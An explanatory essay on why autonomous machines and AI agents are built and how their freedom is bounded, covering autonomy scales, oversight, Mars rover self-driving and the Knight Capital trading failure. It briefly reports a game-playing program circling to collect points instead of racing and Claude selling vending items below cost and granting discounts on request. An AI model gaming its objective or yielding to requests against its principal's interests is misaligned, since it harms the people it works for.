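# Why Autonomous Machines Are Built and Why Their Freedom Is Limited

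## What is an autonomous machine, and what is traded when its freedom is limited?

An autonomous machine chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person deciding each one. Examples include aircraft autopilots, driverless airport trains and Mars rovers. AI agents are also autonomous machines. They are AI systems with tools for actions such as running code or sending messages. People build autonomous machines for work that is tedious, dangerous or impossible for a person to do. They withhold some of the freedom the machines could use because they doubt the machines' reliability or aims. The usual result is *bounded autonomy*, the freedom to choose actions within limits set by someone else.

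Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *Machine Ethics*, call a machine autonomous if, once people have designed it, it produces a substantial part of its behaviour without their intervention. Their example is the Roomba, a small robot vacuum cleaner that roams around the room on its own, whereas an ordinary vacuum cleaner has to be steered by a person. They argue both for building such machines and for restraining them.

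1. People would like to hand some necessary work over entirely, because it is too dangerous or unpleasant, because too few people are available to do it, or because machines could do it better.
2. No one would feel comfortable letting machines do this work without safeguards.
3. People cannot provide the safeguards by managing every move, because a machine under that kind of management no longer replaces anyone.
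4. The safeguards must therefore lie in the machine, and designers must give it ethical principles to act on.

The second step is a claim about attitudes, and Anderson and Anderson offer no evidence for it. It is plausible for a robot that looks after old people but much less so for a Roomba. The third step is nearly true by definition if a person manages every move, but it is a weak objection to lighter supervision, because someone who approves one action in a hundred gives up only a little of the benefit. The conclusion therefore follows only if the sole alternative to micromanagement is a machine that reasons about ethics, and there are many others. Anderson and Anderson describe one themselves. The designers of a cash machine can foresee everything it might do, so they can build in the safeguards. An eldercare robot will meet situations that its designers did not anticipate, so Anderson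 and Anderson want it to weigh ethical considerations itself.

### Autonomy, automation and uncertainty

The cash machine is automated because it carries out steps that people fixed in advance. Autonomy begins where people cannot fix all the steps. Antsaklis (2020) explains in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* that a designer with perfect knowledge of a machine and its surroundings could program every action ahead of time, leaving the machine nothing to choose. Uncertainty makes autonomy useful. A train between airport terminals faces little uncertainty, mostly variations in passenger flow. A car in a city has to cope with pedestrians who cross unexpectedly, drivers who change lanes without warning, and weather that affects its sensors and braking distance.

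On this view it makes no sense to call a machine autonomous without saying at what. Antsaklis defines a system as autonomous *with respect to a set of goals G under a set of uncertainties U* if it can achieve all the goals in G, in the presence of all the uncertainties in U, by itself and without external intervention. The level of autonomy L is then the product of two measures:

L = M(G) × M(U)

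A machine is more autonomous if it achieves more goals, or harder and more important ones, or if it achieves the same goals under more uncertainty. Antsaklis also writes the level of autonomy as L = M(G) / M(I), where M(G) measures the goals and M(I) measures the outside interventions the machine needs. This version assumes that M(U) × M(I) = 1, meaning that a machine that handles more uncertainty, U, needs proportionally less intervention. A simple thermostat needs someone to change its setting when the residents leave the house or go to bed. A smart thermostat with occupancy sensors pursues the same goal, comfort at the lowest energy use, with less help, so its level of autonomy is higher.

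To apply the formula to the car industry's levels of driving automation, Antsaklis keeps M(G) at 10 and sets M(U) at 0.1 for level 0 and 10 for level 5, so L runs from 1 to 100. These values are chosen to calibrate the scale rather than measured, so comparisons are reliable only when two machines have the same goals and one can cope with everything the other can and more. The formula also draws attention to the option of reducing uncertainty instead of improving the machine. The same machine can achieve more if its designer lays rails, keeps the car in one lane or runs it only in good weather.

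Usage is looser for AI agents. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no standard definition of "AI agent" and treat autonomy as only one of five dimensions along which a system can be more or less of an agent. In defining the term, OpenAI emphasizes independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic emphasizes that the language model directs its own processes and tool use.

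### Being able to act alone and being free to

The word "autonomy" covers two properties, and a machine can have one without the other. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, call them self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Antsaklis's definition mainly concerns self-sufficiency. The limits that designers impose restrict self-directedness.

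A machine with little self-sufficiency and little freedom to act is a burden to its operators. When a machine is self-sufficient but people give it little freedom, Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. Their example is NASA's early Mars rovers, which had advanced capabilities for acting alone. A sizeable team of engineers micromanaged the rovers because failure would have been very costly and NASA did not fully trust those capabilities. The opposite error, over-trust, is letting a machine operate freely in a situation it cannot handle. Even a machine with plenty of both self-sufficiency and freedom causes trouble if the people around it cannot tell what it is doing or why.

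Both errors are mismatches between trust and reliability. *Reliability* is how consistently a machine does what it should across the conditions it meets. *Trust* is a person's willingness to rely on the machine, and it is calibrated when it matches the machine's reliability. People trust some systems that do not deserve it, so Shneiderman (2020) prefers the word "trustworthy" in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. Under-reliance is easier to diagnose afterwards than at the time. NASA had to decide how much to rely on the rovers before anyone knew how they would perform on Mars. Nobody could retrieve them, so caution was not obviously a mistake.

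### Capability and permission

Organisations routinely make this separation for their staff. An employee may be able to do a task alone and still need a manager's approval. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply the same idea to AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first assess an agent's technical capability on a five-level scale, which sets a ceiling on its freedom. They then choose an allowed level at or below that ceiling, based on the possible harm, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who answers for the result. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the company should redesign the application before using it. A very capable system may therefore get less freedom than a weaker one that works within a narrow task. The company deliberately held one of its agents, which does data engineering, below the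 level its capability would have allowed.

A machine's *authorization scope* is what the people responsible for it have allowed it to do, which may be less than it is able to do. One measure of an AI agent's capability is its *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A longer time horizon means an agent can do more, but it does not determine what the agent is allowed to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy itself as a design decision, since developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step.

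Current practice in software development supports this. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports interviews with several safety-critical organisations that confine AI to completing code inside components that people have defined. Another organisation lets agents help write requirements, code and tests, and even analyse legal documents, while people mostly watch. The organisations differ in what they permit, and differences in the available models are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

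Granting permission is a form of *delegation*, which means handing over a decision or task with some room to choose how to do it. The *principal* is the person or organisation the work is done for, and the delegate's *discretion* is the set of actions it may choose from. A delegate sometimes prefers a different action from the one the principal would want, and the gap between the two is here called *bias*.

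Small changes in a task can call for quite different amounts of discretion. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a system that summarises code needs less authority than one that edits it, and a system that recommends a firewall change needs less than one that deploys it. It also proposes that authority should narrow as the evidence behind a decision gets weaker. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) recommends that development teams write these limits down as requirements that state what the system may do, with how much authority, under what oversight, and how control returns to people. It observes that teams currently tend to bury these limits in prompts and software settings.

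### Scales of autonomy

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which distinguished ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers the person all the alternatives, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Sheridan later explained in the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and that the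 original paper never offered it as guidance for design.

*Oversight* is the ability of a person or another system to watch a machine and to approve, stop or correct it. Two common arrangements for oversight correspond to the middle of the scale. A human *in the loop* approves actions before they happen, as at level 5. A human *on the loop* watches and can step in, which is roughly level 6.

For AI agents, Feng and colleagues ask what role is left to the user, who may be a person or another AI system.

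| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and acts only when the user invokes it or approves | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan and takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Gives feedback and pauses the agent, but may be unable to take over |
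| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supplies passwords, approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Plans, acts and gets round obstacles alone | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off-switch |

The paper illustrates the levels with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model and its tools are the same at every level. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 4, it picks and analyses the data itself, and stops when a tool requires an access key. At level 5, it delivers a finished report.

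A single scale of autonomy gives one number to a job with many parts, even though a machine's authority can differ from part to part. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon its debate over levels of autonomy. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the board reasoned that a mission consists of changing functions, many of them simultaneous, and that people and computers can divide each one differently. The interviews in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* include a current example from carmaking, where AI has little authority over the architecture of a system, a moderate amount over building components, and a growing amount over reworking individual modules.

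A scale of human involvement also leaves out how much the machine can affect. Feng and colleagues mention an agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator, which makes it highly autonomous and nearly harmless. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for an agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) calls this reach agency and puts it on a separate axis from autonomy. An agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings but cannot change any record has much less agency than one that files contracts unattended, although neither asks for approval. A tool that sends formal notices only when an official triggers it has high agency but little autonomy.

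Safin and Balta also point out that an *irreversible action*, one whose effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost, remains irreversible even if a human approves it.

Shneiderman has a different objection to one-dimensional scales, which is that they imply more automation must mean less human control. A surgical robot automates a great deal, yet it gives the surgeon finer control over the incision. This is possible because the robot and the surgeon do different things. For any one decision, such as where to cut, either the surgeon or the machine makes the final decision, so the trade-off remains at that level. Scales also have a practical use that their critics tend to overlook. Zheng and colleagues settled on five levels because reviewers from legal, risk and engineering departments have to apply them consistently to many different systems.

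### The trade-off

*Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) argues that the more a machine has to deal with unexpected situations, the more flexible and creative it must be in reaching the goal people have given it, so it needs some freedom to choose its method. Without boundaries, it can pursue the goal in ways that the people affected would not accept, as when a program in a boat-racing game circled to collect points instead of racing. The paper proposes ethical principles as the boundaries, but laws, safety rules and an owner's instructions can also set them.

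The need for autonomy and the difficulty of limiting it both come from the uncertainty in Antsaklis's definition. Designers need an autonomous machine only when they cannot list every situation in advance. In that case they cannot list every harmful action either, so they have to set the machine's limits with incomplete knowledge. Those limits will sometimes block a good action and sometimes allow a bad one. Tightening them allows fewer bad actions but blocks more good ones, and it usually takes up more of people's time. Safin and Balta warn that an agent under too tight a constraint offers negligible practical benefit, which is a milder form of Anderson and Anderson's point about micromanagement.

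Limiting a machine's freedom sometimes makes it no less useful. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that in business software, more freedom led to more failures and no gain in usefulness. That can happen when most of the extra actions a machine could take are wrong. In other cases the limit does make the machine less useful. A Roomba that had to wait for permission at every chair leg, for example, would clean less of the floor without cleaning it any better.

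How far a principal can safely loosen a limit on a machine depends on why the limit was imposed. A long record of good performance is a reason to grant more discretion if the worry is reliability, but it is weaker evidence if the worry is bias. A machine with a slightly wrong aim may pursue it very consistently, and may do well on every task where that aim happens to match its principal's.

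## Why give tedious, dirty and dangerous work to machines?

Roboticists often say that their machines are for "dull, dirty and dangerous" work. The phrase has at least two possible sources. Riek and Irani (2025), in *The Future Is Rosie?*, trace it to Japan's "3Ks", *kitanai* (dirty), *kiken* (dangerous) and *kitsui* (demanding), which describe jobs that mostly fall to migrants and other low-status workers. But "demanding" does not mean "dull", and the English version also has a history in military aviation. In a 2002 roadmap for unmanned aircraft, the US Office of the Secretary of Defense gave an example for each word. One unmanned sentry with several sensors could watch the same area as ten or more human sentries (dull). Unmanned aircraft could inspect areas contaminated with radioactive, chemical or biological agents (dirty), and armed ones could suppress enemy air defences (dangerous).

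*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, 2026) examined how robotics researchers use the phrase in its title, drawing on 919 peer-reviewed papers from 1980 to 2024 that mention it. Only 25 papers (2.7%) defined any of the three words, and only 80 (8.7%) named a specific job. Those 80 papers mentioned 96 kinds of job, most often pilot, soldier and farmer. Other papers gave vague examples such as "industrial manufacturing" or "home care". About a fifth of the papers cited a source for the phrase, but only 15 of the citations led to a definition.

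These counts suggest that the phrase is mostly a stock opening. They are weaker evidence that researchers are building robots for the wrong work, since there is little reason to define boredom in a paper on how a gripper holds a pipe. Nakajima and colleagues worry that the phrase makes roboticists seem to agree about which jobs are undesirable when each is relying on personal impressions.

### What the three words mean

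Nakajima and colleagues take their own definitions from social science:

- Dangerous work consists of occupations or tasks that result in injury or risk of harm.
- Dirty work is physically, socially or morally tainted. A janitor's work is physically tainted, a prison officer's is socially tainted because it involves a stigmatised group, and a debt collector's is morally tainted because people see it as intrusive.
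- Dull work is repetitive and gives the worker little autonomy.

Most of the definitions found in robotics papers came from the military. "Dirty" usually referred to radiation or to chemical and biological contamination, which makes it a kind of danger, rather than to stigma. "Dull" referred to missions that outlast a crew's attention or endurance. The meaning of "dirty" matters for what a robot can fix. A robot that enters a contaminated building spares someone the exposure, but a robot prison guard would not remove the stigma from any human guards who remained.

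Danger is the easiest of the three to measure, usually as injuries per 10,000 workers, but the figures are unreliable. Some studies estimate that official records miss up to 70% of occupational injuries. Workers may be afraid to report an injury or unable to afford time off, and many reporting systems count only injuries that lead to time off. Some people get treatment outside the compensation system, and others never connect an illness with their job. Rates for small occupations also vary widely from year to year. Very few people train elephants, for example, so a couple of deaths would make it look like one of the most dangerous jobs in the country, although most years have none. Nakajima and colleagues therefore recommend using several sources and long-term trends. They add that robots might prevent the most harm in badly recorded work, which is plausible but hard to act on without better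 records.

Stigma and tedium depend on how people see the work. Surveys can rank occupations by prestige, but only the people who do a job can report whether they find it dull. Nakajima and colleagues cite research on women in India who walk miles to collect firewood. Some of the women value this work as time with friends, though an outsider might call it drudgery.

### Tedium and attention

Tedium is a problem for the worker, and it also makes the work less reliable. The classic evidence comes from the 1940s, when Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A person sat alone for two hours in front of a blank clock face while a pointer jumped around it, one step every second.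 Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the person had to press a key.

People missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, about 26% in the second and about 28% in the last. Anyone paying attention could easily see a double jump, so the extra misses came from the length of the watch and the rarity of the signals. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely avoided the decline, so an employer who can afford twice as many watchers has an alternative to a machine.

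This is a good argument for automation. A simple sensor could count the pointer's steps and catch every double jump for as long as it had power. It would need no autonomy, because every signal looks the same. Sorting rubbish is also repetitive, but the items on the belt keep changing, which is a reason to give the machine some autonomy. Riek and Irani describe research at an automated recycling plant where the AI had trouble with wet bags on rainy days and workers repeatedly had to intervene.

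Tedium mainly justifies having a machine do the watching. A camera system has to interpret what it sees to some extent to distinguish a burglar from a fox, but it can then call a guard. Deciding what to do next is rare and probably not boring, so tedium is a weak reason to let the machine make that decision too. Human supervision can also be tedious, since a person who has to watch the automated system all night has the same kind of job as Mackworth's subjects.

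### Danger and remote control

The United States tested nuclear weapons at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in 1946 and sent pilots over the atoll immediately afterwards to gather data. According to GlobalSpec's *Unmanned Aviation*, the pilots wore lead-lined flight suits and crews washed down the aircraft after landing, but radiation sickness still occurred. The military also flew B-17 bombers by radio with nobody on board. These flights made "dirty" work a factor in deciding which missions to give to unmanned aircraft.

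The radio-controlled bombers had no pilot on board, but they still relied on the judgement of a person flying them from a safe distance. Letting the B-17 choose its own route would not have changed anyone's radiation dose.

Remote control also protects pilots from more ordinary military dangers. Reconnaissance aircraft often flew alone and unarmed into hostile airspace, and one American group lost over 25% of its pilots during its first months in North Africa in 1942, compared with 5.5% for American bomber crews. Clark, a US Air Force officer, compares two aircraft lost during the war in Bosnia. After Captain Scott O'Grady's F-16 was shot down in June 1995, aircraft and helicopters searched for him. When a Predator, an unmanned reconnaissance aircraft, crashed in hostile territory two months later, nobody had to search for its crew because they were in a shelter at their base.

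Machines are used to clear bombs for similar reasons. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* names improvised bombs as the leading cause of coalition casualties in Iraq and describes unmanned systems as a natural fit for finding and destroying mines and bombs. "Unmanned" means only that nobody is on board. Bomb-disposal teams commonly steer their robots from a distance, so a trained person still decides whether to cut a wire or fire a charge.

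Danger to workers is a strong reason to move them somewhere safe, but only a weak reason to make the machine autonomous if they can control it remotely. It becomes a reason for autonomy when remote control fails, for instance because an enemy jams the radio, or because the task is too fast or too distant for a person to control. Danger to other people can be a reason against autonomy. Moving a pilot to a shelter does not protect the people under the aircraft, and if the machine is less reliable than the pilot, giving it more freedom puts them at greater risk.

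Remote control also leaves the work tedious. Crews who flew Predators over Iraq and Afghanistan from the United States were safe from enemy fire, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in surveys they had significantly more fatigue, emotional exhaustion and burnout than traditional aircrew on other aircraft that were in high demand and short supply. A December 2006 survey found essentially no improvement since one earlier that year.

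### Labour shortage and cost

The Office of the Secretary of Defense gave its unmanned sentry as an example of dull work, but the advantage it described was that one machine could do the work of ten people. That argument is about labour and would apply even if sentry duty were interesting. Labour shortages and cost often underlie arguments about dull, dirty and dangerous work, but they deserve separate treatment because they justify different machines.

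Riek and Irani accept that some sectors lack workers, but they trace this to causes such as low pay, burnout and the cost of living. They object when governments and companies treat automation as the only remedy. In one of their examples, a Japanese nursing home tried a robot called Hug for lifting residents. Within several days the robot was in a closet. Residents found it uncomfortable, and care workers felt it interfered with caring for people by hand.

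Employers who say that nobody will do a job often mean that nobody will do it for the wage they offer. In those cases, labour shortage and cost are the same motive for using machines. Higher pay can fill one employer's vacancies by drawing staff from another, but it is a less complete answer for a whole country with an ageing population, where the number of workers may be falling everywhere. Riek and Irani are more convincing about particular employers than about such a country.

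Remote control does little for either motive. A remotely controlled machine still needs an operator, so the employer pays for both. The savings start when one person can look after several machines, and how many depends on how long each can work unattended. One person can serve at most two machines that each need half an hour of attention every hour, or ten that each need six minutes, and fewer in practice because some requests will overlap. The case for autonomy is therefore strongest where many machines each meet slightly different conditions.

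Data centres faced this problem in the 1990s. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) argues that managing computers by remote command could not scale beyond simple cases. CFEngine, software that Burgess began developing in 1993, puts an agent on each computer to maintain it according to a policy written by people. Organisations around the world later used it in their data centres. Burgess is not a neutral judge, but central software can send commands far faster than a person can, so if it struggled, people controlling each computer by hand would have done worse. The agents also had little freedom, since the policy specified what state the computer should be in.

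Autonomy can save less labour than it appears to. Nakajima and colleagues point out that companies with driverless cars have employed teams of technicians, unknown to most outsiders, to guide the cars remotely when they got into difficulty. Riek and Irani describe staff in shops and hotels who hurry between self-service machines, entering override codes and cleaning the glass. A fair estimate of the savings has to subtract these workers' wages.

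### Who decides which work is unwanted?

Engineers might be wrong about which jobs people want machines to do. *Beyond Dirty, Dangerous and Dull* (Takayama, Ju and Nass, 2008) surveyed 250 people, recruited online and paid five cents each. Each person rated 28 occupations drawn at random from 812 in a US Department of Labor database, saying whether robots or people would be more capable and which they would be more comfortable with if both were equally capable. The researchers then tested which job characteristics predicted the answers.

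Neither hazards nor routine predicted a preference for robots. Respondents favoured robots for jobs that need memory, keen perception and service to others, and people for jobs that need artistry, judgement and diplomacy. Takayama and colleagues conclude that the three Ds are too simple. However, their statistical models explained only 4–6% of the variation in the ratings, so a characteristic's failure to predict the ratings is weak evidence that it didn't matter to respondents. Respondents also preferred to keep jobs with good pay, security and variety for people, which fits the traditional view.

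A follow-up study, *Should Robots or People Do These Jobs?* (Ju and Takayama, 2011), compared answers from 134 robotics experts and 258 other people. The experts were slightly keener on robots, averaging 4.09 on a seven-point scale against 3.84 for the others. Ju and Takayama also listed the jobs that each group most thought robots should do but could not. The experts' list was software engineer, financial analyst and boilermaker. The non-experts' list was earth driller, motorboat mechanic and setter of grinding machines, which is closer to the usual idea of dirty and dangerous work.

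I would not build much on either list, because 134 experts rating 28 jobs each produce fewer than five ratings per occupation.

The surveys also had conflicting results on whether people prefer robots to work alongside human workers (2008) or replace them (2011). In both surveys, most respondents were rating jobs they had never done.

Riek and Irani readily accept robots for cleaning up hazardous waste and clearing minefields, but they argue that much other "dirty" or "dull" work is unpleasant because of how employers organise it. Looking after old people can be safe and rewarding with proper equipment, enough time and decent pay, and repetitive work can be more interesting when workers control the pace. Sanitation workers and gravediggers usually see themselves positively despite the stigma. Riek and Irani conclude that the people who do a job are best placed to judge it.

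Nakajima and colleagues respond with a worksheet on which designers record evidence about injuries, stigma and routine, along with workers' own views on each. They test it on refuse collection. American refuse collectors suffer injuries and illnesses at 3.6 times the national average rate, and 57% say they continually make repetitive motions. They also enjoy the variety of tasks and the company of their crew. Trucks with an automated side-loading arm would prevent back injuries, but they need only one worker, who would sit in the cab operating a joystick and lose the crew's company and much of the variety.

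Asking workers gives better evidence about tedium than about danger, because they may not have connected an illness with the job. Injury records therefore still matter. Workers also depend on their wages, so their answers about replacing a whole job partly reflect concerns about income. When one of Riek and Irani's projects brought a robot into a hospital, the first thing a nurse said was that it had come to take her job. Asking about single tasks avoids some of this difficulty, since a refuse collector may be glad to have a machine lift the bins but still want a colleague on the truck.

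## Which tasks are beyond people, and when must the machine act without asking?

People can empty bins and steer bomb-disposal robots, even if few want to, but other tasks are beyond them. Those tasks justify different kinds of freedom for machines. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces what is distinctive about human thinking to three limits: people have little time to learn, one brain each with fixed computing power, and no way to copy what they know directly into someone else's head. Machines need not share these limits. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person more than 5,000 years to say aloud.

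Griffiths starts from what people lack in order to explain human intelligence, not to decide how much freedom machines should have. But the same approach is useful for sorting tasks.

| What people lack | Example | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Inflating an airbag | Decide beforehand what should trigger it |
| A timely link | Driving on Mars | Choose the destination and mark areas to avoid |
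| Capacity for volume | Sending thousands of share orders a minute | Check a sample and cap the total |
| Skill | Proving a theorem that has defeated mathematicians | Check the proof, or have a computer check it |

If people cannot act in time, they cannot approve each action either, so they have to set the limits beforehand. If they have the time but lack the skill, they may still be able to check the result. The machine can then search in any way, provided that nobody uses an answer until it passes the check. If people can neither do the task nor check the result, they need another reason to trust the machine, such as its record on problems with known answers. High volume can create any of these situations, because people cannot check a million items even if they could check any one of them.

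### No time to ask

An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second of a collision, but a person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a signal. Shneiderman groups airbags with anti-lock brakes, pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and defensive weapons, all of which have to act before a person could intervene. He argues that because failure can do so much harm, these machines need extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring once they are in wide use.

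Most machines that act without asking because people are too slow have very little discretion. An airbag ranks high on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because it acts without asking, but its only choice is whether to inflate. With anti-lock brakes, the driver decides when to brake, and the system only releases and reapplies the pressure many times a second so that the wheels don't lock. The need for speed justifies letting a machine act without permission, but not giving it a wide choice of actions.

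Defensive weapons are a harder case because they must identify a target as well as react to it. Shneiderman also lists the Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War, among disasters caused by excessive autonomy.

Many machines act without asking even when there is time to ask, unlike an airbag, which must inflate before a person could respond. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Agents*, Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Someone could easily have approved each price before the sale, but Anthropic wanted to find out whether an AI system could manage a simple commercial task alone.

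### Signal delay and the Mars rovers

A rover moves slowly enough for a person to steer it, but on Mars it is too far away. Suppose that a radio signal takes 20 minutes to travel between the planets, as it does when they are about 360 million km apart. A question from the rover and an answer from Earth then take at least 40 minutes, even if the operator replies instantly. The number of exchanges that fit into a day is at most

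24 × 60 / 40 = 36.

A rover that needed permission for every metre would therefore cover at most 36 metres a day. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in 2021, drove 411.7 metres on 19 June 2025. It averages about 93 metres an hour when it steers itself, or about 62 metres in the time one exchange with Earth would take.

The planets are usually closer than this. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built and operates the rover, gives an average distance of 225 million km in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). At that distance, 57 exchanges would fit into a day. In practice, contact is much less frequent. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) compares the rover to a driver alone in a desert who gets no more than one phone call a day. Operators therefore have to plan a whole drive in advance.

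The rover's self-driving system, AutoNav, handles the details:

1. People choose the destination and plot waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They can also mark areas that the rover must stay inside or avoid.
2. The rover photographs the ground with pairs of cameras and, as *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) explains, turns the images into a height map.
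3. Navigation software called ENav looks for hazards up to 15 metres ahead, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025), and ranks the possible paths.
4. A separate algorithm checks the best-ranked paths. *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021) describes how it estimates the highest and lowest position that each wheel could reach, and judges the path by the worst case. If none of the best paths is safe, it works through the rest of the list.
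5. The rover follows a path that has passed the check. It stops if it finds no safe path or reaches the time limit for the drive.

The rover has discretion over how to get to a place but not over where to go.

By 11 October 2026 Perseverance had driven 45.22 km, farther than any other vehicle on another world. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) reports that it used AutoNav for more than 90% of that distance, compared with about 5% for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) puts the share at 6.2% for Curiosity, which landed in 2012. Perseverance took five and a half years to break the distance record, which Opportunity had taken almost 15 years to set.

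The 90% figure includes stretches where Perseverance did not choose its own path. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) counts three driving modes as autonomous. By September 2024 the rover had covered 75.1% of its distance in the mode that steers around hazards and 0.6% in a mode that stops at a hazard and waits. For another 15.3%, it mapped the ground but followed the path sent from Earth without using the map. The first mode's share was still about 75% in December 2025, according to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Three-quarters is therefore a better estimate of how much of its route the rover has chosen itself. That is still far more than any earlier rover managed, unless the earlier figures use a much stricter definition.

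People cannot approve each of the rover's moves, but they can revise its limits between drives. Those limits have sometimes been too tight. In 2024 the rover reached rough terrain where AutoNav, with its cautious settings, could not find an acceptable path, and people had to guide it manually for two months. Later that year it kept stopping on ground too featureless for it to measure its own movement by comparing images. The planners switched off the rule that caused the stops and, for the next drive, required only one successful measurement every 20 metres, because Maimone and colleagues report that the rover can free itself even after its wheels have turned for that distance without moving it forward.

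By early 2026 the main limit on how far the rover could go in one drive was that it didn't know exactly where it was. Its estimate of its position could be off by up to 35 metres after a long drive. If that error meant it might be too close to a possible hazard, it stopped, and people could take a day or more to work out where it was and send new instructions. Since February 2026 the rover has been able to locate itself to within about 25 cm by matching its photographs to maps made from orbit. JPL first tested the method on data from 264 earlier stops, and it was right every time. The processor that runs it has some damaged memory, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if the results agree.

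A rover may need to drive itself even when the signal delay is short. A signal takes little more than a second to reach the Moon, so people on Earth can steer a rover there. But the *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025) rules out having people direct the driving on a proposed 2,000 km journey across the Moon. The rover would have to travel at about 1 km an hour, and signal relays would be available only some of the time.

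Undersea vehicles have a similar problem because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. A vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which travels at about 1.5 km a second and carries little data. A cable provides a better link but limits where the vehicle can go. Engineers can therefore sometimes choose between improving the link and giving the machine more freedom to act without asking.

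### Knight Capital and the missing limits

A machine that acts too fast for anyone to approve its actions can also repeat a mistake many times before anyone can correct it. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in its order router, a program that split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened.

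The router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop it from sending orders once it had traded enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installing new software missed one of the eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so on 1 August the missed server began sending orders with no working counter to stop it. In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own.

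The router had almost no discretion, so poor machine judgement did not cause the failure. A clerk with the same wrong instructions would also have sent too many orders, but slowly enough for a colleague to notice.

The SEC found that Knight lacked several limits that could have worked without a person:

- Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. Another part of its system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this information to the router.
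- It had no procedure for halting the router when the router behaved abnormally.
- It had no cap on the firm's total exposure that would automatically block new orders. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop anything.

Knight had a limit on prices, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212.

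The $2 million limit would have been enough if Knight had connected it to the router. The unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion. If they built up at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so the account passed its limit in about one second. An automatic stop at that limit might sometimes have interrupted legitimate trading, but that would have cost far less than $460 million.

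Knight relied on people instead. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault to those servers. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, the first under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control such risks. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

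### Doing a task and checking it

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube, which a computer can solve from any position in 20 moves or fewer by using a huge table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves. People couldn't memorise the table, but they can easily make the computer's moves and see whether the cube is solved. Checking that no shorter solution exists is much harder, so how easily people can check an answer depends on what they asked for.

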